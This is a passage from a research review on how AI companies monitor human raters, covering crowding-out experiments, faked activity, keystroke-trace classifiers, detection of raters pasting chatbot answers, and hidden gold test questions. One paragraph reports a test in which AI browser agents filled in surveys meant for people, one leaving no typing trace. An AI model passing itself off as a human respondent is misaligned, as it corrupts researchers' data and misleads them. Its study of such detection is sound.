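| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Principals who imposed the five-point minimum earned about 24 points on average, compared with 50 for those who left the choice free. A minimum forces selfish agents to give a little more, but it makes generous agents give less. If one agent would have given 40 points and another nothing, a ten-point minimum might reduce the first agent's contribution to 20 and raise the second's to ten, so the average would fall from 20 to 15. A higher minimum forces selfish agents to give more, which is why the loss almost disappeared when the minimum was 20 points.

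Many agents said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Another version of the game supports this explanation. When the rules, not the principal, imposed the minimum, agents did not hold back in the same way. They seem to have disliked the principal's decision to control them rather than the minimum itself.

Later results were weaker. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with minimums of five and ten points four times, with a total of 476 students. Some agents again gave less under control, but the effect was mostly small and usually did not make control a bad choice for the principal. Crowding out probably does happen, but the effect is usually smaller than Falk and Kosfeld's largest figure.

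It may also be smaller online. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) ran a similar game both in a laboratory and over the internet, where people were more anonymous and further removed from each other. Control worked significantly better online. Agents still rewarded principals who chose not to control them, but less than in the laboratory. The online version is probably the most relevant to rating platforms, whose workers may never learn the name of anyone at the company.

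None of these games involves monitoring in the usual sense, because the minimum is certain and nobody can evade it. An employer who watches workers learns only some of what they do and has to decide how to respond.

### How much monitoring is too much?

The economist Bruno Frey argued in 1993 that the effect of monitoring depends on the relationship between boss and worker. When they know each other, the worker takes tighter monitoring as a sign of distrust and cares less about the work. When the relationship is abstract, as in a competitive market, there is no trust to lose, so monitoring mainly disciplines the worker.

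In *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?*, Dickinson and Villeval (2004) tested this with real work and audits. Agents moved a marker along a curve on a computer, and a height of 75 counted as good work. They could take slow steps for free or pay for fast ones, and reaching 75 cost them 20 points on average. The principal chose the probability of an audit, from 0 to 100%. Probabilities up to 20% were free, and higher ones cost steadily more.

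An agent earned 100 points if there was no audit or if the audit found good work. An audit that found a height between 40 and 75 reduced this to 60, and one that found less than 40 reduced it to 20. Reaching 40 cost nothing. A selfish agent therefore compares the 20 points that good work costs with the expected penalty for stopping at 40, which is the audit probability m times the 40 points lost:

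m × 40 ≥ 20, so m ≥ 0.5

Good work is in a selfish agent's interest if audits happen at least half the time. The agent does the minimum if audits are rarer, and nothing if there are none.

The researchers also varied the relationship between agent and principal. Some agents faced a different, anonymous principal each time. Others kept the same principal, introduced themselves at the start and knew that the two of them could discuss each other's decisions at the end. In half the sessions the principal earned more when the agent did more, and in the other half the principal received a fixed fee.

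Most agents worked harder when audits became more likely, even when they had met the principal. Dickinson and Villeval found that audits crowded out effort only when the two people knew each other, the principal profited from the agent's effort, and the audit rate was higher than necessary in theory. A principal paid a fixed fee gains nothing from an agent's extra output, so the agent has less reason to see the audits as greed.

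A significant share of agents also did good work when the principal chose not to audit them. These are the agents whose motivation monitoring could crowd out. Principals could not tell in advance who they were, and most chose to monitor.

Freelance rating meets the second condition, since the platform profits from the work, but usually not the first. It might meet the first when a small team of specialists works with the same project manager for months. On this evidence, intense monitoring would be riskier in such a team than on a large anonymous platform.

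### What workers do instead

In most of these experiments, people could show resentment only by working less on the monitored task, while a real job offers many other ways. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, Belot and Schröder (2013) hired 91 students for an ordinary-looking job in which they could work carelessly, hand work in late or steal.

Each student took home 780 euro coins worth €114.70, identified the country and value of every coin, and returned them the next day at a time they had chosen. One group received a flat €20. For the other two groups, the researchers checked one of the four boxes of coins. Students in the lenient group lost €1 if that box contained more than ten mistakes, and those in the strict group lost €15 if it contained more than two.

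Strict monitoring reduced mistakes by 40%, while lenient monitoring did not reduce them. But the share of students who returned the coins late rose by 35% under either kind of monitoring. About 10% of the students stole coins, whether or not the researchers monitored their work.

Belot and Schröder conclude that the monitored students resented the distrust and retaliated by being late, which hurt them less than other ways of retaliating would have. Lateness wasted the researchers' time but carried no fine, and stealing would have felt much worse. The extra time needed for careful work could explain the lateness of the strict group but not of the lenient group, which was just as late without working any more accurately.

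Each group had only about 30 people, so a few late students could noticeably change this result. Monitored students also usually had to come back another day for the rest of their pay, and that annoyance may explain some of the result. Rating platforms often make people wait for approval too, so for raters the annoyance is arguably part of being monitored.

A resentful rater has similarly easy ways to retaliate, such as not reporting problems. Good raters tell the platform when an instruction makes no sense or when both answers in a comparison are wrong in a way the form doesn't cover. They are paid little for this, and nobody can easily prove that a rater noticed a problem and said nothing. If monitoring makes raters stop reporting these problems, the platform's records will look no worse.

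### Hiding good work from the boss

Workers also hide things that their employer would want. *The Transparency Paradox* (Ethan Bernstein, 2012) describes a huge mobile phone factory in China where students worked undercover on the assembly lines. Managers could see everything from the factory floor. The workers had found faster ways to assemble phones than the official procedure, but they went back to the procedure when a manager approached, because explaining an improvement was more trouble than hiding it. They taught the students to do the same.

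Bernstein then had curtains hung around four randomly chosen production lines. Over the following five months, those lines produced about 10 to 15% more than the others. Workers behind the curtains could try things out, swap tasks and solve problems together without being watched.

Four lines is a small sample, and new curtains might have pleased workers for other reasons, though the gain lasted. The factory still counted the phones and defects on each line, and workers on a line could still see each other, so the curtains only stopped managers from watching how people worked. A factory can manage without that view because a finished phone either works or doesn't, whereas a rating company usually can't sort judgments so clearly into right and wrong.

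### Auditors who don't record their hours

Accounting firms have long experience of this through time budgets, which resemble an AET. A firm quotes the client a fee, works out how many hours the fee covers and divides them among the parts of the audit. Auditors whose recorded hours exceed the budget look inefficient. Otley and Pierce (1996) surveyed senior audit staff at large firms in Ireland and found that tight budgets were associated with two kinds of misconduct.

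In premature sign-off, an auditor marks a step as complete without doing it. For example, an auditor who should compare 40 invoices with the delivery records might compare ten and sign for all 40, which makes the audit worse. Auditors who under-report time do the whole job but record fewer hours than it took, finishing it in the evening or at the weekend. This doesn't harm the audit, but it makes the firm's records wrong. If the firm uses those records to plan next year's audit, it will again allow too few hours for whoever gets the job.

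Raters with an AET can either report their time honestly or hide some of it. Suppose a comparison takes ten minutes to do properly and the AET is eight. Half the raters stop at eight minutes with some claims unchecked, and the other half stop the timer at eight and finish off the clock. The company's data will show that everyone completed the task in eight minutes, so the company can't tell the careful raters from the careless ones and has apparent proof that eight minutes is enough.

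Monitoring for billing is unlikely to reveal unbilled work, because companies use it to find hours that a worker claimed but did not work. They have much less reason to search for work they got for free.

### Faking activity

Other workers fake the signal directly. A mouse jiggler is a small device or program that moves the cursor so that a computer never appears idle. Some are turntables that the mouse sits on, so nothing has to be installed on the computer. In 2024 the bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to look as if they were working, as Bloomberg reported from regulatory filings.

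The dismissals show that employers sometimes catch people faking activity, but not how many people do it, since those who succeed don't appear in the filings. Mercor says it looks for simulated activity. It also takes screenshots, and a moving cursor on an unchanging page might look suspicious. But a worker who knows this can use a program that changes pages as well. Each improvement in detection makes faking harder, but it doesn't make activity a better measure of careful thought.

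A waiter could fool Restaurant Guard only by stealing less blatantly, which limited the amount stolen, but a worker who fools an activity tracker can get away with doing no work at all. Workers can also game the checks by having an AI model write the answer or by sharing the answers to test questions.

### When deterrence outweighs resentment

The studies conflict less than they appear to, because they varied how likely people were to get caught and how much they would lose if they were. Suppose a rater can gain $10 by padding a timesheet, and getting caught costs $100. A conscientious rater also feels guilt, which is as unpleasant as losing $12. If monitoring weakens this rater's sense of responsibility, as Thiel and colleagues believe it does, the guilt might fall to the equivalent of $4. Another rater feels no guilt, with or without monitoring. Each rater cheats if the gain is larger than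 the expected penalty plus the guilt.

| Monitoring | Chance of getting caught | Cost of cheating to the conscientious rater | Cost of cheating to the rater without guilt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | $12, so stays honest | $0, so cheats |
| Weak | 5% | $9, so cheats | $5, so cheats |
| Strong | 20% | $24, so stays honest | $20, so stays honest |

In this example weak monitoring is the worst choice, because it leads one rater to start cheating without stopping the other. The numbers are invented, and guilt may fall much less than it does here. But the pattern is consistent with the coin experiment, in which lenient monitoring caused the resentment and only strict monitoring reduced mistakes. It may also explain why people cheated more under surveillance in an experiment with no real punishment, while waiters stole less once their manager received a list of names.

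The chance of getting caught depends mainly on what the company watches. The call centre phoned the supposed donor and the restaurants compared bills with payments, and both checks could show that someone had cheated. Keyboard inactivity is weak evidence of cheating because the rater may be reading, so a platform that relies on it must either ignore most cheats or punish people who were working. If it punishes honest raters often enough, being honest no longer protects them much, which weakens the deterrent further.

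### What to expect from freelance raters

Crowding out should be a smaller problem with freelancers than with regular staff. Freelancers rarely know anyone at the company, many work for several platforms, and few expect the company to return their loyalty. Frey's argument, the anonymous sessions in Dickinson and Villeval's experiment, and the online version of the control game all support this prediction. A platform with a poor reputation among its raters may have hardly any goodwill left to lose.

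But goodwill towards the company is only one reason to work honestly. A doctor who reviews medical answers may care a great deal that the model doesn't give dangerous advice, whatever the doctor thinks of the platform. We can learn little about this motive from the experiments with students and anonymous partners. The loss of responsibility that Thiel and colleagues describe might still weaken that motive, since people can hand responsibility to a monitoring system even if they never felt loyal to its owner.

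Weak ties also make deterrence less effective, because a freelancer may have little to lose. In the earlier example, a rater saved $2.50 by clicking through a comparison. If removal from the platform would cost that rater $600 in lost income while they looked for other work, a 0.4% chance of removal makes cheating unprofitable. Someone who already has accounts elsewhere might lose only $25, so the chance must be 10%. A rater can also reduce the loss by buying a replacement account. AlgorithmWatch's reporter bought one for $70, and if returning costs only that much, the platform needs to catch about one careless comparison in 28 to make cheating unprofitable.

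Monitoring would therefore do most to deter raters who depend on one platform and have a good record there, and least to deter those who trade accounts and never planned to stay. The second group contains more of the people the platform wants to catch.

A platform could find out which effect dominates by copying the call-centre experiment. It would secretly check a fixed share of everyone's work and randomly vary how much checking raters could see. If deterrence dominates, raters who see more checking should submit fewer invented answers. To detect resentment, the platform would also have to measure something it does not reward, such as how often raters report confusing instructions.

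## Can recordings of keystrokes and screens show who is rating carelessly?

A mouse jiggler works because the simplest activity trackers record only whether a computer is in use. A full activity trace also records details such as how long a rater read before the first click, whether they scrolled back to the question and whether they pasted in an answer. Since 2011, researchers have tried to use these details to predict how good the work is. Their predictions often beat chance, so they can help a company choose what to check, but they are wrong too often for a company to use them to decide who should lose their work.

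### From clicks to a prediction

The idea comes from Rzeszotarski and Kittur's *Instrumenting the Crowd* (2011). They put a script on a task's web page that logged every click, key press, scroll, mouse movement and change of window, and when each happened. Their software turned each log into features, which are numbers such as the delay before typing, the distance scrolled, the number of pastes and the time spent in other windows. They used these features and the known quality of each piece of work to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort cases into groups. A platform could run such a classifier on new work and flag whatever resembles the bad examples. The cursor and keyboard logs in noyb's complaints against Outlier would be enough to build one, though this doesn't show that Outlier has done so.

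Suppose two workers are tagging the same picture. One scrolls straight to the form and types two tags without a break. The other looks at the picture, types a tag, scrolls back up for another look and types a second. Their logs would differ even if their tags were equally plausible.

Rzeszotarski and Kittur tried the method on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. In one task, workers earned five cents for ticking the nouns in a list of 40 words. The classifier predicted whether each worker had got at least 80% of the words right, and it was correct for 83.2% of the 185 submissions. Predicting that every worker passed would have been correct for 62.7%. But the classifier relied partly on how many boxes the worker had ticked, which comes close to grading the answers. Without data on clicks and ticked boxes, it was correct for 78.3%.

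In another task, workers tagged four images, and human judges decided that 17 of the 114 submissions were cheating. The classifier agreed with the judges 93% of the time, using only the time taken and the number of different characters typed, but even labelling every submission honest would have been right 85% of the time.

The last task, in which workers read a passage and answered nine questions about it, was the closest to rating AI answers. The scores predicted from workers' traces had a correlation of only 0.26 with their actual scores, so the traces accounted for about 7% of the variation. Pasting was, if anything, a good sign, since many successful workers had copied their written answer from the passage.

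### Predictions about new people

Another weakness of the noun results is that only 21 people produced the 185 submissions, so the classifier could train on some of a person's work and then be tested on more work by the same person. When Rzeszotarski and Kittur added each worker's identity to a model's behavioral data, the correlation between its predictions and workers' exact scores rose from 0.33 to 0.89.

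*Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) therefore tested its classifiers on workers whose data had not been used to train them. The data were 3,984 judgments by 106 MTurk workers on whether a web page was relevant to a search. The best classifier correctly predicted whether a judgment was right 68.8% of the time. Assuming that every judgment was right would have scored 65.6%, and a classifier modelled on the 2011 one scored 60.4%.

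Traces are most useful when a company knows nothing else about a rater. For workers who had already made some judgments, past accuracy was a slightly better predictor than traces (69.6% against 68.4%). A short record may be enough, since *A Glimpse Far into the Future* found that crowd workers' accuracy was very stable and could be predicted from their first five tasks.

Recordings also reveal more about some kinds of work than others. *Clickstream analysis for crowd-based object segmentation with confidence* (2016) describes research on tracing the outlines of objects in images, where the number of points in the outline and the time taken were good predictors of quality. People do most of that work with the mouse. Recordings can also reveal a particular shortcut. *Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms* (2020) identified a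 group of people on a forecasting platform who looked at the chart of everyone's average forecast and often submitted exactly that number.

### Why most flagged raters may be careful

Even a much better classifier would wrongly flag many careful raters, because careless raters are usually a minority. If 50 of 1,000 raters are careless, and a classifier flags 80% of them and 10% of the careful ones, it flags 40 careless raters and 95 careful ones.

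| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careless raters | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Careful raters | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged raters, or 30%, are careless. If the platform suspends every flagged rater, it suspends more than two careful raters for each careless one. For nine in ten suspensions to be deserved, the flag would have to wrongly mark no more than about 0.5% of careful raters, instead of 10%.

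This example assumes a more accurate flag than Goyal and colleagues achieved. A classifier this good at spotting wrong judgments would have been right about 87% of the time on their data, while theirs was right 69% of the time.

A platform might wait for a second flag before suspending anyone. If the errors were independent, 32 careless raters and about ten careful ones would get two flags, so 77% of those suspended would deserve it. But a careful rater probably gets flagged for a lasting habit, such as reading for a long time without touching the mouse. If the same 95 careful raters were flagged each time, only 32 of 127 suspensions would be deserved, a smaller share than after one flag.

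Those mistakes would also change who is left to rate. A platform that kept removing people who click and scroll little while they read would end up with a larger share of raters who click and scroll a lot, whether or not their judgments were better.

### What a recording leaves out

Careful readers type very little, so a lack of keystrokes doesn't show that a rater is careless. A screen recording doesn't show it either, because the page stays still whether the rater is checking a calculation in their head or watching television.

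Speed is just as ambiguous, because someone who has judged 500 answers on a topic may recognise a common error in seconds. The students who labelled Setswana tweets sped up mostly while they still agreed with each other, so a classifier that had learned to associate slowness with care might have scored them lower as they gained experience.

Rzeszotarski and Kittur had to drop 15 of 200 noun submissions because the workers' browsers did not send logs. A platform that treats a missing log as suspicious would accuse some workers because of the browser they used.

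Raters can also imitate a careful trace once their pay depends on it. Rzeszotarski and Kittur combined long runs of scrolling into a single event so that nobody could look busy just by spinning the mouse wheel. But a rater who learns that pauses count in their favor can do something else for 30 seconds before each click. In the 2011 and 2018 studies, the researchers analysed the traces after the work was done, so workers had little reason to fake them. The accuracy figures may therefore be too high for a platform that uses traces to decide pay.

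### Raters who paste in AI-written answers

Copying from a chatbot is easier to see in a recording than inattention because it often involves a distinct action. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that several contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for doing this. The project's internal rules prohibit ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and even AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). If a developer pays for human judgment but gets a chatbot's, it may train its model on another model's habits, such as a preference for long answers.

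The first estimates of how often crowd workers use chatbots date from 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries of medical abstracts and ran it on summaries from MTurk workers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the test on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. Using a chatbot was unusually tempting because the task was laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, and nobody had told these workers not to use one.

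Later researchers looked for more direct evidence. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, then compared the keystrokes with the text by hand. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, flagged people who copied a survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per open question, or who admitted using AI. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly with the times when those people were working on Prolific.

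| Source and period | Platform and task | Share with AI help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, June 2023 | MTurk, summaries | 33–46% of 46 summaries |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, July 2023 | Prolific, summaries | 33–35% of 168 summaries |
| Asher and colleagues, May–July 2025 | Prolific, three studies | about 9% of 928 people |
| Xu and Malkin, July–August 2025 | Prolific, survey | 8% of 50 people |
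| Xu and Malkin, July–August 2025 | MTurk, survey | 84% of 49 people |
| Sehgal and colleagues, December 2022–February 2026 | Prolific, all kinds of study | 1% of 712,930 submissions |

The last figure is a share of submissions, while the 2025 figures are shares of people. Of the 408 people in Sehgal and colleagues' data, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but most did so rarely. 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher than 1%, because three-quarters of these people also used other chatbots. It could also be lower, because the researchers chose regular ChatGPT users.

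Some of the 84% on MTurk may have "admitted" using AI only because they clicked at random. About 41% of MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

These are all research tasks. The firings at OpenAI's contractors show that people do it on AI training projects too, but not how often.

### How reliably can a platform detect copying?

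Pasting alone proves little. In the June 2023 study, workers pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, often phrases from the abstract. Even a strict version of the classifier labeled 26 of those 41 as human work. A mismatch between keystrokes and text is better evidence. If a 60-word answer arrives after nine key presses, the rater did not type it into that box, though they could still have dictated it or drafted it in another program.

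Xu and Malkin found most other signals much weaker. Suspected AI users made about as many mouse clicks as everyone else (an average of 72, against 69). Frequent switching between browser tabs identified them with 79.9% accuracy, but assuming that nobody had used AI would have been right 77% of the time, because only 46 of the 199 people were suspects. Suspected users were also slower, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, so a check for unusually fast work would not have caught them, though the difference in speed could be due to chance. The copying rules are also hard to evaluate, because Xu and Malkin developed them on the same people and had no independent record of who had used AI.

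Good answers don't prove that raters did the work themselves, either. In Asher and colleagues' studies, the people who had apparently outsourced their answers outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

AI help is even harder to detect with the kinds of judgments that AI companies often buy. A rater can photograph two answers with a phone, ask a chatbot which is better and click on its choice, without pasting anything. More than half of the assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data included help with a choice, a rating or another fixed-format answer, which Prolific's AI detector does not check. Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of all assisted submissions, including all 60 in which the chat showed that the instructions had banned AI.

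Screenshots would catch some of this. If a rater consults a chatbot on the same screen for 20 seconds, a program that takes one screenshot a minute has a one in three chance of recording it, and one that takes a screenshot every ten minutes has about a 3% chance. Neither program can record what the rater does on a phone.

AI agents that operate a browser for the user leave different traces. Xu and Malkin tested three in February 2026. Gemini's refused to take part, Perplexity's triggered paste events, and Claude's filled in the boxes without any keyboard or paste events. The two that took part usually disclosed that they were AI when the survey asked. Fully automated answers seemed rare that spring. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that a study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of responses from 12 survey companies, but about 16%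 from a thirteenth.

Judging a person's answers together may be more promising than judging each one separately. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that AI use shows up in patterns across a respondent's answers. A few people do most of the copying, so a platform that could identify them would solve much of the problem. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, removing the 5% who relied on ChatGPT most would have lowered the rate of copying from 1% to 0.4%.

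### Does asking or blocking help?

In July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to different instructions and obstacles. A classifier estimated that 27.6% of summaries involved AI without restrictions, 24.0% when the researchers directly asked people not to use it, 24.1% when they disabled copying and pasting, and 15.8% when they did both.

Prolific's *How do I prevent AI generated responses in my study?* advises researchers to ban AI and explain why, and says this cuts AI use from 10.9% to 7.1%. The same figures appear in the 2023 experiment, but they count only the most clear-cut cases, and their margins of error overlap widely. Xu and Malkin's newer test was also inconclusive. The number of suspected AI users fell from four in 50 to none when people were asked to promise not to use AI, but that could easily be chance.

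Blocking pasting has side effects. When Xu and Malkin disabled it on MTurk, their estimate of AI use fell from 84% to at least 27.5%, but 29% of people gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Another 14% or so left no keystroke data, perhaps because they had disabled the script. Blocking also removes the best sign of copying, and raters sometimes have a good reason to paste, such as to quote the sentence they think is wrong.

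Asking workers not to use AI takes little effort, but it may lower the quality of their work. In the 2023 experiment, people who were directly asked not to use AI wrote summaries that kept fewer of the important terms, even among summaries that the classifier judged to be written by humans.

### Three uses for the same recording

A company can use activity traces to find faults in a task, to choose which work to check again, or to score people. How much a wrong prediction matters depends on the use.

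A company can use these recordings to find faults in a task without judging any individual rater. If 10% of raters normally get flagged and 40 out of 100 get flagged on one task, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, and the instructions may be confusing. The company can delete the raters' names before it looks at the data. Chamberlain and O'Reilly's *User Performance Indicators In Task-Based Data Collection Systems* takes a similar approach, applying data from Phrase Detectives, a game in which players label text, to interface design. Clearer tasks plausibly produce better labels, but that is not the same as a measured gain from using the recordings.

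The evidence is better for **choosing work for a second look**. In the example with 1,000 raters, an auditor who checks the 135 flagged people finds 40 careless ones, compared with about seven when checking 135 people at random. Goyal and colleagues simulated a similar policy with their relevance judgments. Their program started with one judgment per page and requested another only when the existing ones looked unreliable from the traces. It needed 9% fewer judgments than a majority vote of all of them and was slightly more accurate (67.4% against 66.2%). An auditor should still check some unflagged work to find careless raters the flag missed and to notice if raters have learned to imitate a good trace.

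Scoring people is the riskiest use of these recordings. Goyal and colleagues improved the final labels by giving more weight to judgments with promising traces and ignoring the least promising. This raised accuracy to 72.0% at best, compared with 64.9% for a majority vote. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because many pages had only two judgments, and a majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two people. But weighting by the predicted quality of each judgment worked better than weighting by the predicted accuracy of the person who made it. A company can therefore get the benefit without ranking its raters, and it can still pay a rater in full when their judgment counts for less. The study of copied forecasts similarly recommends training people who copy or inviting them less often, but paying them the same as everyone else.

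## Do hidden test questions keep raters and reviewers careful?

Unlike a screen recording, which shows how a rater worked, a gold question checks whether the rater's answer was right. Because gold questions look like any other task, a rater who wants to pass has to treat every task as a possible test. They are good at catching people who click at random, but much worse at telling a careful expert from someone who skims, because the tasks with the most certain answers are usually easy. Hidden tests may help more with reviewers who look for rare faults, since planted faults can make people better at finding similar real ones.

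### How platforms make and score gold questions

To make hidden test questions, an expert usually answers a sample of tasks, and the platform keeps the ones with a clear answer. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters is Gold*, list what a good set of test questions needs. The answers should be objective. In a multiple-choice task, each option should be right about equally often, or a rater who always picks the same one could score well. The questions should resemble ordinary tasks, and raters should rarely see the same question twice. But the set has to be small, because the platform pays an expert to write the answers and then pays raters for answers it already has.

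A program can generate extra test questions more cheaply, for example by changing an already answered task so that the old answer becomes wrong. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites evidence that this can keep quality high without raising costs.

Checco and colleagues also describe the default settings of Crowdflower, a crowdsourcing platform that later became Figure Eight. New workers took a quiz of ten gold questions. Each page of ten tasks then contained one gold question, and workers had to get at least 70% of the gold questions right. This is a lenient test if each question has only two options, because someone who guesses at random has a 17% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right.

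### How many questions does a test need?

A score on a short test is partly luck. If a rater answers each question correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 right is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(20 − k), for k from 16 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions the rater gets right. A rater who is right 90% of the time passes with probability 0.96, and one who is right 70% of the time with probability 0.24. A coin-flipper's chance is 0.006. So the test keeps out almost everyone who guesses, but lets through about a quarter of the mediocre raters.

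The platform can make the test stricter or longer. Raising the pass mark to 17 lowers the weaker rater's chance of passing to 0.11, but it also fails 13% of the better raters. A longer test reduces both kinds of mistake.

| Gold questions | Pass mark | Passes if right 90% of the time | Passes if right 70% of the time | Pay for answering them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 38% | $30 |
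| 20 | 16 | 96% | 24% | $60 |
| 40 | 32 | 98% | 11% | $120 |
| 100 | 80 | 99.9% | 2% | $300 |

The last column assumes six minutes per comparison at $30 an hour and leaves out the cost of writing the questions. Testing is also slow, because if one task in ten is a gold question, a rater has to do 200 tasks, or 20 hours of work, to answer 20 of them. Answering 100 would take 100 hours. In the first 20 hours, a rater who is right 70% of the time will have delivered 180 ordinary judgments, about 54 of them wrong.

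The more often good raters are tested, the more likely they are to fail at some point. A rater who is right 90% of the time and gets 20 new gold questions every month has a 41% chance of failing at least one monthly test in a year. A platform that removes people after a single failure would lose many of its good raters. It would do better to combine each rater's answers over several months, or to have an auditor review the work of anyone who fails.

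### Why raters ease off as tests get longer

These figures treat a rater's accuracy as fixed, but raters can choose how hard to try. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice with a principal-agent model. The company first announces a base payment and a bonus for passing a test of n gold questions. The rater then chooses the level of quality, θ, that best balances expected pay against effort.

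The benchmark is an ideal case where the company can see θ and pay for the level it wants. In practice, a careful rater sometimes fails through bad luck. In the model, raters dislike uncertain pay, so the company has to offer more to make up for the risk. Its loss compared with the ideal case depends on how often a rater who works as hard as the company wants still misses the bonus.

If raters never changed their effort, longer tests would soon remove this problem. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a 4.3% chance of failing a test with 20 questions, but less than a 0.1% chance with 100. But the same rater could let their accuracy slip to 85% and still pass the longer test about 93% of the time. If the company raises the pass mark in response, the rater's accuracy will be close to it again.

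The rate at which longer tests help follows from how much a little more effort improves the rater's chances. Measured quality varies around θ, and if the luck in a single question has a standard deviation of 1, the luck in the average of n questions has a standard deviation of 1/√n. With a pass mark of τ, a small increase in θ raises the chance of passing at the rate

√n / √(2π) · exp(−n(θ − τ)² / 2)

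The rater adds effort until this rate, multiplied by the value of the bonus, equals the cost of a little more effort. That cost does not depend on n. As n grows, the factor √n grows too, so the exponential has to shrink by the same factor to keep the two sides equal. This requires n(θ − τ)² to be roughly log n, which gives

θ − τ ≈ √(log n / n)

The rater therefore keeps a safety margin of about √(log n) standard deviations above the pass mark. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that bad luck exceeds this margin is of order 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 to 400 questions reduces that chance by a factor of only about 2.3. Liu and colleagues also prove that no pass-or-fail bonus that gets raters to work at the ideal level can guarantee a rate faster than 1/√(n log n).

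A company can do better by dropping the pass mark and letting pay rise steadily with measured quality. A companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), shows that the company's loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many questions cut it to a quarter. But the company has less control over how hard people work than it does with a pass mark, which lets it hold effort close to a level it chooses.

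The theory probably exaggerates how finely raters adjust. They would have to know the pass mark and the number of gold questions, and many platforms don't disclose how they score people. A rater who doesn't know the scoring rule may aim further above the likely pass mark to be safe, or may give up trying to work out the rule.

### Certain answers and an ordinary appearance

Liu and colleagues draw two rules from the model. Gold questions should have highly certain answers, because if careful people disagree about a question, a wrong answer isn't evidence of carelessness. Gold questions should also look like ordinary tasks, because the model is based on the assumption that raters put the same effort into both.

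Liu and colleagues find suitable comparisons by picking those for which an existing reward model's predicted probability is closest to 0 or 1. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded choice in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons with the most extreme probabilities. They suggest that experts then review the selected comparisons and discard bad ones.

The expert check matters because a reward model can be wrong even when its confidence is high. If it was trained on the choices of hurried raters who favored a confident tone, its confidence may be highest on a pair in which the confident-sounding answer contains an error. Without the check, a rater who found the error would fail the gold question. This method also does little against raters who copy from a chatbot, since comparisons that are easy for a reward model are probably easy for a chatbot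 too.

Liu and colleagues tested their questions on Prolific with 90 people. Each person made nine comparisons, choosing the safer of two answers to prompts on topics such as smuggling weapons or bullying a classmate. Two of the nine were test questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, these were gold questions chosen by the reward model. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added line stating which answer to pick, a common kind of attention check in surveys.

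| Test questions | Accuracy on the other seven, both tests right | Accuracy on the other seven, at least one test wrong | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The gold questions separated better raters from worse ones somewhat more clearly than the attention checks did. But each person answered only seven other questions, so the gap between better and worse raters was larger by less than a third of one question per person. With 45 people in each condition, that difference could easily be chance. The attention checks were also an odd test, because one told people to choose an answer explaining how to make a former partner feel bad, although the task was to choose the safer answer. Some of those who failed may have been following the main instructions.

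The experiment also had no group without test questions, so it can show which questions identify accurate raters but not whether hidden tests make anyone more careful.

### Why easy questions reveal little about hard judgments

The two rules conflict when the ordinary work is hard. People can usually judge a comparison at a glance if nearly everyone agrees on it, while even experts often hesitate over the comparisons that most need a careful expert. Liu and colleagues avoided the conflict in their experiment by choosing seven ordinary comparisons that also had fairly clear answers.

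Suppose a careful rater gets 99% of easy comparisons and 85% of hard ones right, while a rater who skims gets 95% and 55%. On a test of 20 easy questions with a pass mark of 16, the careful rater passes practically every time and the skimmer passes 99.7% of the time. The platform would conclude that both are excellent, although the skimmer does little better than chance on hard comparisons. If ten of the 20 questions are hard, the careful rater still passes 99% of the time, but the skimmer passes only 39% of the time.

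A test question can be hard and still have a certain answer. A mathematical problem can take an hour to solve but have only one right answer, and a computer can test whether a program works. For other material, the company can insert a subtle error into an answer that experts have checked. It then knows which version is worse, however long a rater needs to find the error. This is much harder to do for judgments of taste, such as which of two poems is better. Raters may reasonably disagree about these, and platforms have to score them without a known answer.

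### When raters pool what they have seen

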